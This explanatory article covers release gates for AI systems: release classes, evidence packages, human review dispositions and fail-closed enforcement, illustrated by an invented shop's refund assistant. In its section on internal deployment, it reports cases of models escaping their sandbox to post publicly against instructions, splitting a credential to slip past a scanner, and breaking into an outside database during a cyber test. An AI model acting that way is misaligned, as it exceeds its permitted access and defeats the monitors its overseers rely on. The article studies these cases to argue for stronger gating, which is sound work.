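# Release gates for AI systems: release classes, human review and fail-closed enforcement

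## What a release gate is

A release gate is a checkpoint that an AI system must pass before it reaches a wider set of users. After someone reviews the test results and the plans for handling failures, the release goes ahead, goes ahead with conditions, or stops. *Model Release Gate*, a glossary entry from the security guidance publisher NHI Management Group, describes the core idea as a release that is "conditional, documented, and reversible". The entry also notes that vendors disagree about where the gate belongs, with some placing it in machine-learning engineering and others in risk management or change management.

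A release is any step, at launch or later, that exposes an AI system, or a changed version of it, to a new use or a wider set of users. Examples include expanding access from fifty testers to five thousand customers and giving an existing assistant the power to issue refunds.

### From training to the public

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output). The developer then refines the model for particular tasks and for better conduct, a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by a team of more than 30 people, notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. As a result, there is no single point at which a model is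 finished.

The developer then tests the model, and often starts using it internally before the tests are finished. This internal deployment includes any use within the company beyond testing the model itself, such as writing code. The developer may then offer a limited preview to selected customers, followed by a production release, in which the system serves its intended users or other systems under normal operating conditions. Some developers also publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run the model.

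A gate can come before any of these steps. It usually comes just before production, but if that is a company's only gate, no gate covers what its own staff do with the model in the months before.

Most companies that release an AI system have never trained a model, and they join this path late. An invented example is an online shop that sells kitchen appliances. Its website assistant answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders and can issue a refund of up to £50 without an employee's approval. The shop rents the model from a developer and adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation), a filter that blocks some replies, and a list of tools the assistant may use.

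The developer now offers a newer, cheaper model. The shop's product team wants to switch to it and rewrite the system prompt at the same time, because the old prompt is full of workarounds for the old model's behavior. The filter and the refund tool will stay the same.

The switch is a production release, although it looks like maintenance to the team because customers get no new feature. Once it happens, every customer will be talking to a different model under different instructions. The artifact, meaning what the shop releases, is the exact combination of model version, system prompt, filter, tool permissions and settings.

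### Test, review, record, enforcement

People use the word "gate" for four different things, and many problems arise when they have one kind but believe they have another.

An automated test is a program that runs the new version and scores its output. The shop might keep 400 past customer questions with known good answers, put each question to the new assistant and count the failures. The glossary entry from NHI Management Group gives an almost identical example, in which a customer-support model is not fully deployed until somebody has tested how often it invents facts, whether it hands the right cases to a human and what it refuses.

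Such a program can also turn scores into a recommendation. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes one for systems that look up documents before they answer. Each measurement is set so that a failure blocks the test case, calls for review, or only appears in the report. One blocked test case blocks the whole run. If the program can't evaluate any of the cases, the result is "not evaluable". If even one case is unevaluable or needs review, the run goes to a person. The result is "promote" only when the run has none of these problems, so missing evidence can't produce a pass.

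A human review is a judgement by a named person or body with authority to refuse the release. The reviewers work from an evidence package containing the test results, a risk assessment and the rollout plans. *AI Assurance* (2026), a proposed testing strategy for companies, treats review and automated evaluation as separate layers, neither of which replaces the other. The shop's 400 questions cover only what somebody thought to ask, and a reviewer can raise other concerns, such as whether a £50 refund limit chosen for the old model still makes sense for a new one that may approve refunds more readily.

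The approval record is the stored decision: who approved which exact version, for what kind of release, when and on what conditions.

The enforcement point is the place in the release system where a release without a valid approval is automatically blocked. For the shop, it would be a step in the deployment program that checks for an approval record for the new version and keeps the old assistant running if there is none.

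A company can have the first three and still be unable to stop a release. Suppose the shop's tests show that the new assistant pays refunds on orders that never existed. The reviewer reads the results and clicks "reject", and the review system stores the rejection. That evening, an engineer who hasn't seen the rejection runs the usual deployment script. The script isn't connected to the review system, so it releases the rejected assistant to customers.

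In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports a case of this kind from her own work on AI systems that write and run code. She had built an approval queue to keep certain decisions for humans, but an audit showed that missing components let scripts bypass the path that should have waited for a person. More generally, she argues that an approval step may only record a click that could not have changed the action that followed. This is one engineer's account of her own systems, and she doesn't estimate how common the fault is, but it shows that an approval queue can work without functioning as a gate.

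She also separates mechanical gates, which block an action until some condition holds, from attentional gates, which show a person evidence and ask for a decision. A mechanical gate may enforce a condition that has little to do with safety, and a reviewer at an attentional gate may approve without reading the evidence. A release gate with mandatory human review needs both kinds, so that the mechanical gate blocks the release unless the reviewer approves it.

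Without that link, the gate works only if people choose to respect it. *IACDM* (2026), which sets out a method for developing software with AI help, calls a gate in a purely human process a social convention, because the people it constrains can waive it, rush it or declare that they have met it. People often follow such conventions, but they are least likely to do so just before a deadline.

### When the check itself breaks

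Often a gate gets no yes or no from review, because the review never took place, the approvals database is down, or the tests crashed halfway. A gate is fail-closed if it refuses the release when a check is missing, broken or undecided, and fail-open if it lets the release proceed in those cases.

Designers of electric door locks face the same choice about power cuts. Some locks need current to stay locked, so they release when the power fails. Others need current to open, so they stay locked. The correct design depends on what the door is for.

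A door on an escape route has to open so that people can get out. NSI, a British inspection body, explains that under the standard BS 7273-4 electrically powered locks should release on a fire alarm, on loss of power or when somebody uses an override. The English building guidance, as a poster on a fire-service forum quotes it in *Building Regs*, adds "system error" to the list, so a lock should also open when its electronics malfunction. A hospital's drug store, where the lock protects the drugs, should stay locked when the power fails, because thieves could otherwise get in during a power cut.

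A release gate's default should depend on whether a version is being released or withdrawn. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter but insiders can use to leave in an emergency. Similarly, an AI release gate should block a new version from reaching customers when the checks fail, but let the company replace a bad version with an earlier approved one without waiting for a database to recover.

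Failing closed usually does the appliance shop little harm. If the approvals database is down on the evening of the switch, customers use the old assistant, which worked yesterday, for another night. But when the new version fixes something dangerous in the old one, blocking the release is itself harmful.

A gate can also fail open without anyone noticing. Another of Jarmak's systems had a hook, a small program that runs automatically before an action, meant to block any code change until someone had reproduced the fault the change was supposed to fix. On a machine that lacked one required program, the hook stopped enforcing the rule.

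Lock makers call a door "fail safe" if it unlocks in a power cut, but computer-security writers often use the term to mean the opposite. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) lists both senses and describes them as opposing design alternatives. It advises writers to define the term or, if they mean that the system stays secure, to use "fail-secure". The terms "fail-closed" and "fail-open" avoid this ambiguity.

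### The origin in computer security

The idea behind a fail-closed gate is half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) dealt with how to stop one user of a shared computer from reading or altering another's files. Two of its eight design principles apply almost directly to releases.

The first is fail-safe defaults, in the security sense of "safe", meaning that the system refuses access unless something explicitly permits it. The paper traces the idea to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965 and gives two reasons for it. One is that the designers of a large system will not have thought properly about every object, so the system should refuse access to any they overlooked. The other is that faults are easier to notice. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep out people who should get in, and they complain, so the fault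 is found quickly. A bug in a mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let in people who should be kept out, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

For a release gate, "release on Friday unless someone objects" is a bad rule because it treats silence as consent, even if the reviewer was ill on Thursday or an objection went to the wrong inbox. Under the rule "release only with an approval", the same accidents delay the release, and someone asks why.

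The second principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder include access during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people tend to switch checks off. They are also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The shop can change its assistant through the deployment program, and possibly also through a web page where a manager can edit the system prompt and a recovery script that rebuilds the server after a crash. Checking only the deployment program leaves the other two routes unchecked. An approval from Monday is also the result of an earlier check, and if someone rewrites the prompt on Wednesday, that approval doesn't cover the new version.

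The paper's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement about whether the access is needed. A compulsory human review before release is a prescript in this sense.

None of this proves that a release gate built on the two principles will work. The paper is about access to stored information, and it presents the principles as warnings drawn from experience rather than absolute rules. There is also more pressure to get around a release gate, because a blocked release can hold up a whole team with a launch date, while being locked out of a file frustrates one user.

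### What is peculiar to AI releases

Software companies have gated releases for decades, and much of what they learned applies unchanged. Three features of AI systems make the job harder.

There are many ways to change how an AI system behaves. Besides new weights, a sentence added to the system prompt can alter thousands of replies, a looser filter can let through what the old one blocked, and a new tool permission can turn a wrong answer into a wrong payment. Changed settings can break ordinary software too, but an engineer can usually trace their effects, while nobody can work out every reply a revised prompt will lead to. According to NHI Management Group, the usual mistake is to approve a model once and never review it again after the data, prompts, tools or context have changed.

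Tests also only sample behaviour, so passing them doesn't prove that a system will always behave correctly. Suppose the shop's new assistant handles all 400 test questions correctly. If the questions are a fair and independent sample of what customers ask, and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)^400, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. A perfect score is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with roughly one failure in every 134 conversations, or about 150 a month for a shop that has 20,000 conversations a month.

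Even that figure assumes that the model behaves in the test as it will with customers. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. It also says that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. People had to decide whether those safeguards were enough.

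*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents counter-arguments to a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In one, the reviewers accept that capability tests give valuable evidence about a model at one point in time, but argue that these tests can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm without assurance about the developer's processes and organisation. The shop's assistant is far less dangerous, but its reviewer has the same reason to ask how the team will notice a failure that the 400 questions missed.

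Finally, a developer cannot recall published weights, because other people hold copies and can run or modify them without asking. The shop can put its old assistant back within minutes if the new one misbehaves, although it cannot undo the refunds already paid. For published weights, the enforcement point works only once, before publication. Saltzer and Schroeder described the general problem in 1975. They used the phrase "putting strings on information" for keeping some control over information after releasing it to somebody else, and they found that few systems did this and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

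### Release class

Release steps differ widely in what can go wrong and whether it can be reversed, so companies apply different checks to them. A release class is a category of release, such as internal use, limited preview, production or open weights, that determines which checks are required. The term has no standard definition. Companies speak of stages, tiers, channels or environments, and some products split the idea into parts. For example, *AGO AI Quality Gate* has an "evaluation profile" that sets which failed measurements block a release.

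Whatever the class is called, somebody has to assign it, and they can get it wrong. The shop's team, for example, thinks of its new model and prompt as maintenance. If the deployment program requires human review for production releases but not for maintenance, and the team chooses the class on the form, a gate working as designed will let the new assistant reach every customer without human review.

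## Sorting releases into classes

The appliance shop's team can call its new model "maintenance" because nobody has defined the word. On a better form, the team would answer factual questions about the release, and the class would follow from the answers. Five questions largely determine the class: who gets access, whether the company can withdraw the release, what the system can do, what has changed since the last approval, and what people will use the system for.

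### Five questions

Releases are most familiarly sorted by who gets access, but access is a poor guide by itself. A small audience can justify lighter checks, because twenty testers who know that an assistant is on trial will probably report a strange refund, while a customer may keep the money. But if a model can break into computer systems, a small audience is not enough reason for lighter checks, even if only twenty engineers can use it.

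A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a voluntary framework for companies that build or adapt large models, classifies a release as restricted when people use the model through a controlled interface without getting a copy of it. The developer can then monitor use and cut off access. It can do neither once people have the weights on their own machines.

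A model's capabilities can trigger checks even when nobody plans to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. This kind of rule applied to OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, and then extended its strictest monitoring to every internal use of the model that involved tools.

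The company should compare the new version with the last one that a person approved, which may be several releases old. Partnership on AI recommends a new round of governance when an update significantly expands what a deployed model can do. A narrower change, such as a stricter filter, may need less governance.

The last question is what the model will be used for. A mistake leads to a misleading paragraph if the shop has the model summarise product reviews, but to a wrong payment if the same model decides refunds.

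If the answers point to different classes, the release should go in the strictest one, because a small audience doesn't make a dangerous capability safe. "Don't know" should also count as a strict answer, because otherwise a team will have a reason not to find out.

### From class to review

The table below is a synthesis of published schemes and company practice. No organisation uses it in exactly this form.

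| Release class | Who uses the system | Can the company withdraw it? | Review required first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | People and programs that test the system in an isolated environment | Yes, if the isolation holds | The owner of the environment confirms isolation and monitoring. A dangerous capability triggers a human review even here. |
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff and automated tools, for real work | Yes, but not the system's past actions | A reviewer from outside the development team approves the permitted uses, tool access, monitoring and means of stopping the system. |
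| Limited preview | Selected outsiders who know that the system is on trial | Yes, by closing access | A named reviewer approves the group, the safeguards and the conditions for stopping or expanding. |
| Production | The people or systems that the product is meant to serve | Usually, but not its past effects | A named person or body reviews the full evidence package and approves the exact artifact, with a rollback that the team has tried out. |
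| Open weights | Anyone | No | A senior body reviews the production evidence, plus tests of what the model can do after others strip out its safeguards. |

Classifying the shop's update takes a few minutes. Every customer will talk to the new assistant. The shop can restore the old one quickly, but it can't easily recover refunds. The assistant can pay out £50 without human sign-off. Both the model and the system prompt have changed since the last approval. The assistant's use stays the same and includes handling money. The update is therefore a production release and needs a full human review.

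Even a model with a perfect test score could fail up to about 150 times a month. If every failure were a wrongful refund of £50, the shop would lose £7,500 a month. The reviewer can weigh this pessimistic upper bound against the saving from the cheaper model.

The shop could first offer the new assistant to 200 customers who agree to try it. That would be a limited preview with its own approval. Extending the assistant to everyone afterwards would be another release, even if no files had changed, because it would have a different audience.

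### What published schemes sort by

Partnership on AI's guidance combines two of the five questions. It has a checklist for each pairing of a model type, such as "frontier" for the most advanced models, with a release type. The requirements increase with the model's capability and with how widely the developer makes it available.

The checklist for a frontier model behind a controlled interface starts before development, with a published plan for testing and risk management. Before release, the developer gives outside researchers access to the model for further tests, documents its limits for the companies that will build on it, and sets up safeguards against unsafe uses. After release, the developer monitors the model, reports incidents, and keeps criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring it.

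Partnership on AI's checklist for closed development has eight items, fewer than half as many as its restricted-access checklist. The developer still looks for new risks, protects the model against theft, tests it internally and has both staff and outside experts attack it to find faults. But the checklist omits the items on monitoring, incident reporting and retirement, and the separate item on safeguards against unsafe use. A developer could therefore follow all of it without having to monitor what the model does for its own staff, which looked more reasonable in 2023 than it does now.

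DataRobot, which sells software for running and monitoring models, bases its classes on consequences. Its customers label each deployment as critical, high, moderate or low in importance, and can require approval for changes to the more important ones. This handles some cases that an audience-based scheme gets wrong, since an internal model that sets a retailer's prices may matter far more than a public one that suggests recipes. The weakness is that the person who chooses the label may also be the one who would have to wait for approval.

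### Internal deployment as a class of its own

For a developer of advanced models, risk begins before the public launch, although many companies treat the launch as its start. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a non-profit that evaluates such models, lists three dangers that a test just before launch does little about: outsiders may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended. All three could happen before the launch review.

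*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, gives several reasons why an internal version could be riskier than the public one. Researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" models, which comply even with harmful requests. Safeguards can make a model less useful, so staff have a motive to loosen them. An internal system may also have access to things no customer would get, such as the company's code, its computing clusters, or the tools for training the next model.

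Internal use can also last a long time. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. They recommend testing systems before internal use begins, setting rules on who may use them and for what, and creating two bodies to supervise internal deployment decisions and enforce the rules.

Much of this was conjecture in 2025, as the report acknowledges. It found no public evidence of what internal systems had permission to access. Some evidence has appeared since. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises a November 2026 OpenAI account in which staff can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

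OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the most detailed case. The company had given some staff monitored access to a model that could work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), found one, and published the result. In another task, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential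 into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed it whole.

OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this behaviour, so the company paused internal access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to hold on to its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

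This is OpenAI's own account, without counts or rates, and the company cautions that a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour. It is still good evidence for a separate internal release class. A single gate before public release would have come too late, because the public never had access to the model. OpenAI also could not fully undo the GitHub post. It closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cite it.

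Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* covers this case and a worse one from the same month, in which OpenAI models escaped a test of their cyber abilities and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such events to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not even passengers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that outside testers who see only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

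In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI similarly divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it is less sure how the model will behave. Once staff use the model for practical work, isolation offers less protection, so the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

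### Waiting periods

A release class can also impose a waiting period. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one for every new model that advances the frontier. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that, for the first 14 days after training, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at developing future ones. This is meant to slow a loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor.

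The rule restricts one use and is much weaker than what Amodei recommends for the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends a period of 60 to 90 days and wants it written into law. Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time.

The company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay, and that the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems.

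A stricter design, proposed three weeks earlier in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), would start a waiting period when the developer files a model's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one of the model's weights would almost certainly produce a different one. Until the period ends, the developer could use that version internally only for safety testing. The period would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with one specific incident.

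The two rules differ most in who can tell when the period started. Anthropic counts from the end of training, and when training ends is partly a matter of definition. A filed hash gives an outsider a date and an exact version. But each further round of training produces a new hash, so somebody must decide when a later version is close enough to the tested one to share its waiting period. The proposal also covers only models that are "substantially more capable" than the last one to complete its wait, and the developer makes that classification first. The proposal would penalize developers who wrongly claim that a model is exempt, though the size of the penalty is still to be settled.

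How much a waiting period achieves depends on its purpose. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) test waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 14-day wait delayed the arrival of superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible, and it counts against the 14-day rule as a way to slow progress.

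Ordinary software offers a more encouraging parallel for using the wait to find faults. Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026) describes Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to the outside code a project relies on. It now waits at least three days before proposing an ordinary new version. A review of 21 well-known attacks found that people usually caught the malicious version within hours, so a short delay would have kept most of them out. A GitHub product manager concedes that the delay does little against a backdoor planted and left dormant. Nobody has published a comparable study of how long faults in a new AI model take to surface. OpenAI found its long-running model's faults by letting people use it, which suggests that a fortnight's wait without serious testing would reveal few faults.

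The timing of releases across classes also matters. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, which its author presents as an unpolished first version, warns against delaying a public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Holding back only the public version can widen the gap between what the developer has and what outsiders can examine. Whether such a delay is cautious therefore depends on what staff do with the model in the meantime.

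### One model in several classes

One model can belong to several classes, because a developer can release it to different people with different safeguards. For example, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra needed extra layers of safety in both development and release, as CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026).

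In the table's terms, the public version is a production release and the restricted one is a limited preview. They are different artifacts even if the weights are identical, because the safeguards are part of what OpenAI releases. Approval of the public version therefore doesn't apply to the restricted one. Classifying releases by audience size alone would give the more dangerous version the lighter review. For the restricted release, the reviewer has to ask who the testers are, how OpenAI knows that, and what happens if one of them shares a password.

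In November OpenAI determined that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released externally. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had already been using the model internally, under controls similar to those on external use. An ability to speed up AI research matters most inside a company that does AI research, so for this risk internal deployment may deserve stricter review than external release, which reverses the usual order.

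### How releases end up in the wrong class

The simplest error is to leave the class blank. Suppose the shop introduces release classes in March, but a deployment script from January sends no class. If the program defaults to "testing only", the script can release anything to customers with the lightest checks. When a class is missing, misspelt or otherwise unrecognised, the program should refuse the release or treat it as production.

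Teams can also avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones, sometimes without meaning to. The shop might require review only when somebody raises the refund limit by more than 20%. Four rises of exactly 20% would then take the limit from £50 to about £104 without any review. Measuring each change against the version that a person last reviewed prevents this. The first rise would still pass, but the second would need review because it would take the limit to £72, which is 44% above the reviewed limit of £50.

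The third error is to treat a prompt edit as just a configuration change. Engineers often release changes to settings faster than changes to code because they think code is where the danger lies. Drawing on published accounts of failures, paddo (2026) argues in the software blog *The Rollback Is the Product* that configuration, data and automation triggered the worst outages of the past year, even where the underlying defect was in the code. Those outages involved ordinary software, and the case is stronger for language models. In 2025, for example, an edit to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok changed what it posted in public.

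The file type and the length of an edit don't reliably show which class a release belongs to. A shop manager might correct the spelling of "warranty" in the prompt or add "be generous with unhappy customers". Both edits change one line, but the second could double the refunds. A workable compromise is to move plain facts such as opening hours out of the prompt into a separate list with its own light check, and to send any change to the instructions to a reviewer.

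Urgent repairs need a faster route, but people will also try to use it for releases that don't belong there. Dependabot lets security updates skip the three-day wait only after someone has published an advisory about a known flaw, so calling an update urgent is not enough. The shop could likewise reserve its fast route for changes linked to an open incident.

### Letting software choose the class

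Sorting releases takes time, and the number of changes is growing. paddo cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which changes that went through without review rose by 31.3%. An obvious response is to have software pick out the releases that need human review.

Meta's *Diff Risk Score* (2025) describes a language model that reads a proposed code change and estimates how likely it is to cause a serious incident in production. Some Meta teams used to freeze major parts of the codebase during sensitive periods such as the holiday shopping season. With the score, they can let low-risk changes through. During one partner event in 2024, Meta's engineers made more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked, and the company says the impact on production was minimal. Meta is assessing its own tool, and the score predicts incidents in running software,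 so a change that works as intended but misleads teenagers could still be rated low-risk.

Meta's product risk reviews cover that second kind of harm, and the company's plans for them met more resistance. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of these reviews, in which staff had examined new features for risks to privacy and society. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new and complex questions. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

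Former employees objected that launching faster with less scrutiny would create more risk, and that product managers are not privacy experts and are not rewarded for acting like them. One former employee said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta went ahead, and in October 2025 Business Insider reported that the company was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automation had taken over part of the work.

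Meta's defence is sound if the low-risk label is accurate, but that label depends heavily on answers from the team that wants to launch. The shop can easily avoid part of this problem by having a program compare the new artifact with the last approved one, detect changes to the model and the prompt, and set the minimum class accordingly. The team can then ask for a stricter class, but only a reviewer can grant a lighter one.

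## What the reviewers see and what they may decide

The shop's program has detected a new model and a new prompt, so it treats the update as a production release, which a person has to review. Suppose the reviewer is the head of customer service. She didn't work on the update, and her staff will handle the complaints if it goes wrong. The product team sends her an evidence package. She asks questions about it and makes a decision, and the review system stores it with any conditions and objections.

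Srivastava (2026, *R-BED*) proposes a method for getting from test results to such a decision. The worked example is also an assistant that pays refunds. Nobody has yet shown that the method leads to better decisions, as Srivastava acknowledges, but it is useful here because it defines each step precisely.

### The evidence package

The table lists what a package for a production release should contain. It combines fields from Srivastava's method with the company practices described earlier.

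| Item | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact artifact: model version, prompt, filter, tools, permissions and settings | The approval will cover this combination and no other. |
| Every difference from the last approved version | Old evidence may no longer apply to the parts that changed. |
| The team's claims about the system, with pass marks set before testing | A team that picks the pass mark after seeing the results can always pass. |
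| The number of tests and failures, and the failed cases themselves | An average can hide ten failures with the same cause. |
| The names of the people who ran the tests | Builders tend to test for the problems they already had in mind. |
| Possible harms, including a severe but plausible one | The average loss can be small even when a disaster is possible. |
| Evidence that each safeguard works | A safeguard can exist on paper and stop nothing. |
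| A list of what nobody tested | Good results elsewhere can distract from a gap. |
| Plans for rollout, monitoring and rollback, each with an owner | Some faults appear only after release, and somebody has to act on them. |
| Objections from staff | Otherwise the reviewer hears only from people who want the release. |

The pass mark determines how much testing is enough. In Srivastava's method, the evidence supports a claim about a failure rate only if the highest plausible rate is at or below the mark. After 400 clean tests, the shop's highest plausible rate is about 0.75%. That is enough testing if the shop decided beforehand to tolerate one failure in a hundred, but if it decided on one in a thousand, it needs 2,995 clean tests.

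Safeguards need their own tests, because they determine how many failures turn into harm. Srivastava writes the expected loss from one kind of failure as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average size of the harm

The shop's earlier worst case of £7,500 a month assumed that every failure led to a wrongful refund, so the middle factor was 1. A check in the payment system that looks up the order number should lower that factor. To measure the reduction, the team has to make the assistant fail on purpose, with and without the check.

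In Srivastava's illustrative example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the check and 1 of 80 with it, a rate 24 times lower. Because the samples are small, a cautious estimate compares the highest plausible rate with the check to the lowest plausible rate without it. This comparison shows only that the check cuts harm to about 41% of the rate without it, or less.

Adding a second safeguard may help less than expected. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, they fail together 2% of the time only if their failures are independent. If the shop's filter and its payment check rely on the same order database, they could fail together as much as 10% of the time.

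The kind of test matters too. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, propose a review board that decides when an AI tool for investigating cyberattacks may move from prototype towards production. They separate claims that a controlled software test can establish from those that need stronger evidence, such as a replay of past cases or a trial in "shadow mode", where the tool runs alongside the real work without affecting it. The shop could have the new assistant draft replies to a week of real questions, with its refund tool switched off, while customers see only the old assistant's answers. That would partly answer the objection that the team wrote its own 400 questions.

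For a frontier model, the package is much larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public account of the model's safety testing, has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users, and how well monitors can detect misbehaviour. It includes alignment evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The assessment of dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. The card gives an idea of how much the company's own reviewers have to read, though they may have seen different material.

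### Questioning the evidence

Srivastava keeps the test results, the assessment of the evidence and the decision in three separate records, so that nobody can pass off a good score as an approval. In the assessment, each claim gets one of four statuses. "Supported" applies to the versions and conditions the team tested. "Refuted" means the evidence shows a violation. "Unresolved" means the evidence is missing or too weak, and "not applicable" requires a written reason.

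At the shop, the head of customer service first reviews the claim that the payment system rejects any refund above £50, whatever the assistant writes. She marks it as supported because an engineer from another team tried to issue larger refunds and failed. Based on the 400 tests, she also marks as supported the claim that the assistant answers at least 99% of ordinary questions correctly.

The third claim is that customers can't talk the assistant into refunding orders that never existed. She asks whether anyone has tried to cheat it. Nobody has, since all 400 questions came from honest customers, so the claim is unresolved even though no test has failed.

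She should also ask how independent the testers were of the team that wants the release. Srivastava distinguishes four levels of independence: the team itself, a separate team under the same management, an internal group with its own reporting line, and an outsider with no commercial stake in the result. Greater independence doesn't guarantee a good test, because an outsider who knows little about refund fraud may design a worse one than the shop's own staff.

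### Decisions beyond yes and no

A reviewer who can only accept or reject has a hard choice when a release is nearly ready. Srivastava offers five decisions, called dispositions.

"Deploy" lets the system operate within stated limits until the approval expires. "Restrict" lets it operate under narrower conditions while the evidence is incomplete. "Escalate" passes the decision to someone with more authority. Until that person decides, nobody may use the system beyond what an earlier approval allows. "Remediate" sends the release back to the team, which must fix a specific fault and have it retested independently. "Stop" withdraws the system or one of its capabilities, temporarily or permanently.

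The head of customer service can't choose "deploy". Srivastava's rules forbid it while a claim connected to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, and the shop can't easily recover a refund after paying it.

She could choose "restrict", but trying the assistant on 200 customers would not satisfy the rules by itself. It would limit the number of false refunds, but any of the 200 could still talk the assistant into one. When the possible harm is this serious, a restriction must include a safeguard outside the model that keeps the harm from reaching people, and evidence that the safeguard works.

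She therefore approves the new assistant for 30 days on condition that an employee authorises every refund. The team first has to show that the payment system rejects refunds without an employee's login. This condition changes the assistant's permissions, so her approval covers the restricted version, not the one the team submitted. Shop staff will also spend time authorising refunds, and their wages for that time may exceed what the cheaper model saves in a month.

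If a tester had obtained a false refund, the reviewer would choose "remediate" instead. If the possible losses were larger than she had authority to accept, she would escalate. If she discovered that the old assistant was already paying false refunds, she could stop its use of the refund tool immediately.

Srivastava sets eight rules for "deploy" and "restrict", including an expiry date and a named approver who is separate from the people who own the product. Srivastava also warns that "the rules check a record, not the world". If nobody at the shop had thought of fraud, the package would contain no claim about fraud that could be marked unresolved. The form could then satisfy all eight rules and the assistant could still give money away. Srivastava therefore wants somebody to review the test methods before anyone relies on the results.

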